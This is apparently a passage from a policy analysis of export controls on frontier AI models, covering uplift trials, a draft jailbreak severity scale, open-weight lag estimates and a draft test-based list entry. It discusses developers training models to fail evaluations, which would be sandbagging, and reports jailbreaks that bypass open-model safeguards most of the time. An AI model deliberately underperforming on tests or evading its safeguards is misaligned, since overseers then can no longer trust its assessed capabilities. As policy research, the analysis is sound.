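Researchers need the comparison group because a high success rate may only show that the task was easy. They assign people to the groups at random so that the more skilled participants don't all end up in one group. The increase in success can look large or small depending on whether it is reported as a ratio or in percentage points. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent triples the success rate but adds only 2 points, whereas a rise from 50 to 75 per cent multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 25 points.

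*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of 153 novices from June to August 2025. They worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
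| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, completing the workflow. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

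This is weak evidence that the models were harmless. So few people finished the workflow that, even if the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old, which will usually be a problem for trials that take a summer to run.

The choice of task matters as much as the comparison group. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a smaller trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63 per cent. Models of that period therefore seemed to help a great deal with writing a plan and much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

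Evaluations of hacking may need a different design. When an agent can carry out most of an attack by itself, the user contributes little, so the natural approach is to compare the agent with another agent on the same task. Measuring uplift is then almost the same as assessing comparable quality under Part 768.

### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

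| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain, or uplift | The output takes an attacker further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

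The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however public or easy the technique is. Assessors may not lower the final level, but they may raise it if the sum seems too low, for instance because the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

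*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while one that produces a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that a vast number of servers used. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw in December 2021, assumes no other tool could do so at the time, and rates the jailbreak as severe. If a present-day model does the same thing after a jailbreak, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

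That is a sensible way to rate an urgent report, because it focuses on what attackers have just gained, but it is less suited to deciding whether a model is dangerous. A model that could find Log4Shell unaided in 2021 could presumably find other unknown flaws of similar difficulty, and rating the jailbreak by this one output would miss them. The breadth axis doesn't correct for this, because scoring stops once capability gain is zero.

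Adding up the axes also allows high scores on the others to outweigh how much new ability a jailbreak provides. If each axis runs from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that gives experts a major new ability but works on one vulnerability, takes great skill and remains secret might total 4. One that gives slight help but is universal, easy and public would total 13. The power to raise a rating could correct the first score, but it relies on the judgement that a numerical scale is supposed to constrain.

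The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in where they set its thresholds. If Anthropic's tests were right and the reported answers were the most anyone could get from the Amazon bypass, the bypass would rate CJS-0, and the scale would support Anthropic's case against the June licence requirement. Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. No revised version seems to have followed.

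Fable 5's safeguards rely partly on the same comparison. Anthropic aims to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and is more willing to let it find flaws that they can. As those models improve, more requests become acceptable. Other limits, such as Anthropic's ban on helping with ransomware, do not depend on what other models offer.

### How long before an equivalent is downloadable?

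Open weights are the most important way that AI capabilities become available. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI released in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on short cyber tasks and a closed model from November 2025 on simulated network attacks.

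Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, including one for general ability. The most recent estimate for cyber ability comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
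| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The rows differ partly because they use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is widening or closing. But all the estimates are under a year, and BIS took about a year to revise its chip thresholds.

The models that Commerce controlled in June fit the pattern. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, so either the reduction was modest or the model would have done even better without it. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

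### Is control pointless once the weights are out?

Some critics of the June licence requirement thought it was futile because comparable abilities were already available. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cited the quick reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

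In principle, there is a strong case against requiring a licence for a product when attackers can download an equivalent. The requirement doesn't stop them, but it drives away the developer's customers and may leave defenders with worse tools. In June 2026, however, no open model yet matched Mythos 5. The best, GLM-5.2, performed on AISI's tests like closed models from February or earlier, and an open equivalent to Mythos 5 didn't arrive until November.

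A control that lasted until then could have gained about five months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair software before attackers get similar ones. In the Anthropic publication *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Glasswing's partners had used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The delay helps little if the control also shuts out the people doing the repairs, as the June letter at first did.

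A deeper objection to the availability argument is that each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Suppose an agency permits any model that raises an attacker's success rate by no more than 5 percentage points over the best model already available. If the rate starts at 20 per cent, ten permitted releases can raise it to 70 per cent.

Defenders of the comparison can point out that the agency's tenth decision is still correct on its own. Nobody can recall the first nine models, so blocking the tenth would prevent only the last 5 points. But developers know the rule when they plan their releases, and an agency choosing the rule is responsible for all 50 points.

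The agency could instead measure every model against the tools available on a fixed date. That would stop the creep but cause the same drift that affected the computer controls.

Part 768 deals with one version of this problem. When BIS refuses a licence and the exporter proves foreign availability, the resulting approval covers only the quantities in the application, and BIS will not let the total approved this way grow large enough to defeat the control. The President can also negotiate with the source country, so a government may be able to change what is available. Negotiation cannot withdraw published weights, but it might influence whether a developer publishes the next set.

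The other reply is that a capability available to experts is not necessarily available to everyone. Someone who downloads a very large model still needs expensive hardware, an agent program and enough knowledge to choose a target. For example, in an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. That cost would hardly deter a criminal group, but the researchers also knew which fixes to look at and how to set up the work.

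This barrier is lower than it sounds, because other companies can host an open-weight model and sell access cheaply. Refusals add little to it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM, but AISI also found that safeguards largely failed to impede its tests of GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model.

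### The choice of comparator

Whether a model adds danger depends on what it is compared with. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber ability of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was less capable than closed models already on sale, such as Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 therefore raised the level of danger relative to other open models, but not relative to everything a customer could buy, unless one also counts the closed models' safeguards and their developers' power to close accounts.

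The comparison also depends on who the user is. The table gives invented success rates on a set of hacking tasks. The best foreign model is a hosted service that anyone can use, and the best open-weight model is an American one that users have to set up themselves.

| Tools | Novice | Security expert |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 2% | 40% |
| Best foreign model | 15% | 62% |
| Best open-weight model | 5% | 68% |
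| New model | 30% | 70% |

Suppose an agency controls any model that adds at least 10 points. The new model's effect on novices meets that threshold whichever comparison the agency uses. Its effect on experts meets the threshold only when the agency compares it with a search engine, because it adds 30 points over a search engine but only 8 over the best foreign model and 2 over the best open one. A foreign-availability test would use the 8-point figure, because the open-weight model in this example is American.

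The agency should choose a comparator that matches the danger it cites. A control meant to keep novices from making weapons should be based on what novices can do with a search engine and the chatbots they already use. Commerce's June letter cited foreign military intelligence, whose staff are experts and can run open-weight models on their own machines. The right comparator was therefore the best model they could already get, with its safeguards removed. In June that comparison supported a control on Mythos 5 but, if Anthropic's tests were right, not on the particular answers in the Amazon report. The case for controlling Mythos 5 became much weaker once Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

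## Could an evaluation result serve as a control parameter?

The right comparator shows an agency how much danger a model adds, but a developer still needs a rule for deciding whether it must apply for a licence. A sceptic could argue that no list entry can provide one for general-purpose models:

1. A list entry needs a property that the exporter and the agency can both establish before export.
2. A general-purpose model's dangerous capability varies with elicitation.
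3. An entry must therefore use either a proxy for capability, such as training compute, or a test result under a fixed protocol.
4. Proxies misclassify models, and protocol results go out of date and can be gamed.
5. Listing alone therefore cannot classify general-purpose models.

Chip thresholds also misclassify products, go out of date and lead companies to redesign chips to avoid them, yet exporters use them every day. The conclusion therefore follows only if these problems are too serious to tolerate when the item is a model.

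### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1 is stricter than present practice. An exporter who can't tell whether a part is "specially designed" can ask BIS for an official classification, and a developer could submit a model in the same way. The sceptic can reply that BIS would still need some property to base its answer on, and that the developer would need to know when to ask. Both points are fair, but they support a weaker requirement than premise 1. Somebody must give a binding answer before the export, on grounds that another competent laboratory could check, but the exporter doesn't have to be able to work it out alone.

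Premise 2, that scores vary with elicitation, mainly undermines low scores, since a genuine success counts even if other testers got weaker results from the model. Many models are also so far from any plausible threshold that better prompting would not change their classification. But exporters care about low scores, because these would free them from needing a licence, and the disputed models will usually be close to the threshold. A test can therefore justify listing a model with some confidence, but any decision to leave one off is provisional. BIS already accepts something like this when it asks builders to reaffirm the accuracy of machine tools close to the threshold.

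Premise 3 leaves out some options. An agency could describe a model by its purpose, but that would probably leave general-purpose models uncontrolled. It could name individual models, but the next developer would then have no rule to apply. A more serious objection is that an agency can use a proxy and a test together. Third Way, a Washington think tank, proposes defining the models that need vetting by both training volume and capability. If an agency used compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones needed a licence, a harmless model above 10²⁶ operations would not need a licence once it had been tested. But the agency would still miss dangerous models below that level, because they would never be tested.

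On premise 4, *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives examples of military AI that a compute measure misses. Ukraine's military uses AI models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, can be used to train a small model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These examples are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of military AI in general, but they are weaker evidence about general-purpose models, because both involve specialised systems that an ordinary "specially designed" entry might cover.

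Defenders of using test results as a control parameter usually argue that an agency can revise the parameter, as it revised the computer thresholds. Revision does more to keep the parameter current than to prevent gaming. Nvidia's redesigned A800 was a worse chip, but a model developer can lower a test score without removing the ability being tested, for example by training the model to fail at tasks that resemble the test. Gupta and Reddie favour testing but accept that developers can optimise against a benchmark. Independent testers with secret tasks would make gaming harder, but secrecy would also make it harder for an honest developer to know whether its model is controlled.

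A list entry based on testing could reliably identify some dangerous models, but it could not show that an unlisted model is safe. Catch-all controls would still have to cover unlisted models, as they do unlisted valves, but they would have far more to cover for models.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government has already tried to classify models by what they can do. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce's first letter to Anthropic. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

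The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers, which works like this:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as covered.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

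*New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, suggests the benchmark could signal a move away from the compute thresholds that the federal government had relied on. California, New York and Illinois still define the models they regulate by computing power, according to the law firm Mintz (2026), so a model could be covered by a state and not by the NSA, or the other way round. The federal benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

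The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's treatment of covered models to the Wassenaar Arrangement's treatment of sensors and lasers. It also says the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and the order does not invoke any. But the disclaimer covers only what its own section authorises, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore require a licence for Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order's text. A developer deciding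 whether to volunteer would still have noticed the letter. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was unclassified, though the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked in September for the framework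 to be published.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had already sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' identities and the criteria for granting access, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. The group argues that companies in the scheme cannot know what the government expects of them, and that excluded companies cannot know why they were excluded.

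The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, which revealed the framework only "very partly", in the words of Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this came despite an agreement with the plaintiff in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists what the government withheld:

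| Record | Length | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, business secrets |

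The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or may consider only parts of it classified. The list does show that the scheme is in use. The government was naming partners for early access to a covered model by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so it seems to have applied the category before it finished the rules.

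As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal, and the framework remains unpublished. Senator Mark Warner has proposed replacing the voluntary scheme with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This change would give the review the statutory basis it lacks, but it would also make the secrecy harder to defend, because a company could face a penalty under a threshold it had never seen.

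### How much has to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A developer could train a model on published tasks to raise or lower its score, and NSA tasks may use unfixed flaws in real systems. The case is weaker for the threshold. A foreign government might learn something about American priorities from a threshold of 40 tasks in 100, but it could not use that number to attack anything. The case is weakest for the procedure, such as how long a review lasts and who decides, which has little to do with hacking.

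De Mooy (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026) points out that export control agencies have long published thresholds for encryption and computers while keeping their assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI by pairing a public screen based on computing power or capability with classified tests. The proposal also includes written reasons, a right of appeal, and a fixed time limit with release as the default.

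De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether their models will face review. Of the two screens, only a compute threshold makes this possible, and the agency would have to make clear that models below the threshold are not exempt.

A public practice test would come later, but developers would learn more from it. Suppose the NSA covers any model that completes at least 40 of 100 secret tasks, and publishes 100 practice tasks of the same average difficulty. If each task is an independent draw, a model that completes 25 practice tasks has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching 40 on the secret ones. A model that completes 36 has about a one in three chance, and its developer should ask the NSA. The NSA could keep its tasks secret, and most developers would still know roughly how likely their models were to be covered. The practice set would become less useful as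 developers trained on it, so the NSA would have to replace it regularly.

Developers need notice even though the scheme is voluntary and a developer that misjudges its model breaks no law. Notice would matter less if the scheme stood alone, but an official has said that any model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release, and Commerce has shown that it can require a licence overnight. The largest developers have also read a draft, so it is mainly their smaller competitors who lack notice.

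### Separating the standard from the test

For a machine tool, the International Organization for Standardization writes the test method, the builder takes the measurements, and BIS sets the threshold. Under the executive order, the NSA has most of these roles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that an agency that both sets and applies the standard has nobody outside it to catch its errors.

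The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models before the government decides. These centres have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their contracts limit outside work. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

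Both proposals would improve the scheme without revealing any test tasks. The research centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, since the Defense Department pays for much of their work, but they could still notice a broken test or a scoring mistake. An extra assessor also takes time, and the order gives the government only 30 days with a model. The federation considers the cost manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist.

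### A draft entry

Suppose BIS wanted a public list entry based on a test result. It could read as follows, with an invented test and invented numbers:

> Model weights that, with all safeguards removed, complete at least 30 of the 100 tasks in the Network Attack Test, first edition. A task is complete if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts of up to 50 million tokens each.

The entry would also need notes:

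- An independent laboratory runs the test on tasks the developer has not seen, with an agent program that BIS publishes for each edition.
- The laboratory may first spend up to $10,000 on further training, to remove refusals and bring out abilities that the developer has suppressed.
- BIS issues a new edition every six months, and a result below the threshold is valid only until then.

The test requires completed attacks because knowledge is a poor guide to ability. Gupta and Reddie criticize an existing set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons for this reason. They argue that a model may answer questions about chemical ingredients without being able to work out how to make anything from them.

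Running the test would be cheap. At the AI Security Institute's average of about $10 a run, 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000. Writing 100 realistic new tasks twice a year would be much harder.

The table applies the entry to four invented cases.

| Case | Tasks completed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded hosted product | 4 with safeguards, 45 without | Weights listed |
| Fine-tuned copy | 22 for the original, 41 for the copy | Only the copy listed |
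| Model given new tools | 24 with the published agent program, 37 with a newer one | Not listed until a later edition |
| Openly released model | 60 | Outside the regulations once posted |

If a control list entry used an evaluation result as its parameter, the developer of a safeguarded product might need a licence to copy the weights to a server abroad, however good the safeguards are. This follows the rule for rockets, which ignores operational restrictions, rather than the rule for encryption, which can take a secure lock into account. The entry would not settle whether customers need a licence to use the product, because they never receive the weights. Such an entry could have covered the weights behind Fable 5 in June 2026, but it would not have helped with the bypass that Amazon found.

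BIS could write a second entry for hosted access, based on how the product performs when testers try to get past its safeguards. But a new jailbreak could put the product on the list, and a new filter could reverse that within days. Safeguards are therefore better suited to licence conditions, which an agency can adjust for each developer, than to a list that every exporter should be able to use to check whether its product is controlled.

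The original model completes only 22 tasks even after the laboratory has spent its $10,000, so it is not listed. Then a security company spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy on exploits, and the copy completes 41. The copy needs its own classification because its weights are different. If the original is already abroad, US officials may never learn that the copy exists.

Whether the original should have been listed depends on the training budget in the notes. A budget of $10,000 represents what a small criminal group could spend, while a foreign intelligence service could easily spend $2 million. Gupta and Reddie would count a dangerous ability if a system has it now or could get it through "low-resource modifications". That principle is sensible, but the agency would still have to choose the figure. If it chose a high one, it would list many more models, including some that are harmless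 in most people's hands.

The budget also limits one kind of gaming. If a developer trained its model to fail the test just before submitting it, inexpensive retraining might restore the ability. If the ability did not return, the developer would have made it at least somewhat harder for an attacker to use.

**The model given new tools.** A better agent program has raised the model's score from 24 to 37 without any change to the weights. Because the entry fixes which program is used, the developer has a clear answer for up to six months, though it is out of date for part of that time. An entry that counted any program anyone had written would be more accurate, but a stranger's work could then make a developer subject to it. Exports made before the next edition would stay lawful, and nobody could retrieve the weights.

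De Mooy suggests reviewing the whole agent system and holding responsible whoever assembles it and chooses its tools. But five models and twenty agent programs make a hundred possible systems, and small teams that have never heard of BIS build many of them.

A model that scores 60 is at twice the threshold, but its developer could avoid the licence requirement by releasing the weights publicly. To prevent this, BIS would need an exception like the one for gun files and would have to require the test before publication. The federal framework may have a similar gap, since Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as covering certain models whose code is not public.

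The entry therefore works best for private weights that a company wants to send abroad. Controlling these exports is useful because stolen or diverted weights can't be recovered, but it is much less than people usually mean by controlling dangerous models.

### Five alternatives

The table compares other ways to control the same abilities.

| Method | Speed | Notice | Main error | Enforceability |
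|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0Y521 holding category | Immediate | Public | May describe one product too narrowly | Good for private weights |
| End-use controls | Already in force | Public rule, private facts | Miss users who hide their purpose | Poor for services with millions of users |
| Chip controls | About a year per revision | Public and exact | Miss small or efficient models | Good for shipments, weaker for rented chips |
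| Individual letters | Hours | One company | Depend on evidence that others can't check | Good against a US company, none against a foreign rival |
| Continuous testing | Weeks, once a laboratory exists | Depends on what it publishes | Miss abilities that testers fail to draw out | Depends on access to models and hardware |

In this comparison, the holding category looks better for AI than its record with geospatial software suggests. BIS can use it immediately, but unlike a letter, it produces a public text that applies to every developer. The one-year expiry hurt the geospatial entry but would suit a test result that needs replacing anyway. BIS could put the draft entry in this category while it checked whether laboratories could reproduce the results. The Defense and State departments would both have to agree to the control, so someone outside BIS would also look at the evidence.

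End-use controls avoid the measurement problem, but they work much better for a contract with a foreign laboratory than for an anonymous account.

A letter is the best tool when officials have evidence of an attack in progress, but it is a bad substitute for a rule. The June letter also had an uncertain legal basis. Harvard Law Review considers the obvious alternative, the Treasury's power to impose sanctions. That power already covers some cloud services for Russia, and using it would avoid the question of whether access is an export. But Congress has barred the Treasury from using it to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

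Gupta and Reddie propose continuous testing to correct the chip thresholds. Makers of new chips would have to lend hardware for testing before getting export licences, and owners of large training datasets would provide samples. Researchers would use these to build the most capable systems they could, and CAISI would oversee tests on dangerous tasks. Each test would specify its data, measure of success, operating conditions and hardware. If a dangerous ability turned out to need only mid-range chips, Commerce would have to update its thresholds immediately.

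Under this proposal, the exporter would still apply a plain number, such as total processing performance, and only the government would have to deal with elicitation. This addresses premise 1 of the sceptical argument better than the draft entry does. The proposal would also give CAISI a reason to look for abilities that appear on cheap hardware, which developers of the largest models have less reason to study.

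But the remedy could be impractical. If testers found that a cluster of gaming cards could run a system that discovers software flaws, Commerce would have to control gaming cards, which people can buy almost anywhere. The same problem kept pushing up the old computer thresholds. It is worse for the chips in Gupta and Reddie's evidence from Ukraine, which are far weaker than any the present rules cover. Under the proposal, the government would learn promptly that a chip control had stopped working, but in the cases that worry Gupta and Reddie most, there might be no threshold left that an agency could enforce.

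They also want exporters of advanced capabilities to show that those capabilities "do not materially increase risk". No test can prove that, because a low score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. An agency could reasonably ask a developer to show that a named laboratory, with a stated budget, failed to make the model do certain things. If the law demanded more, careful developers could never export anything, while less careful ones might accept a weak test as proof.
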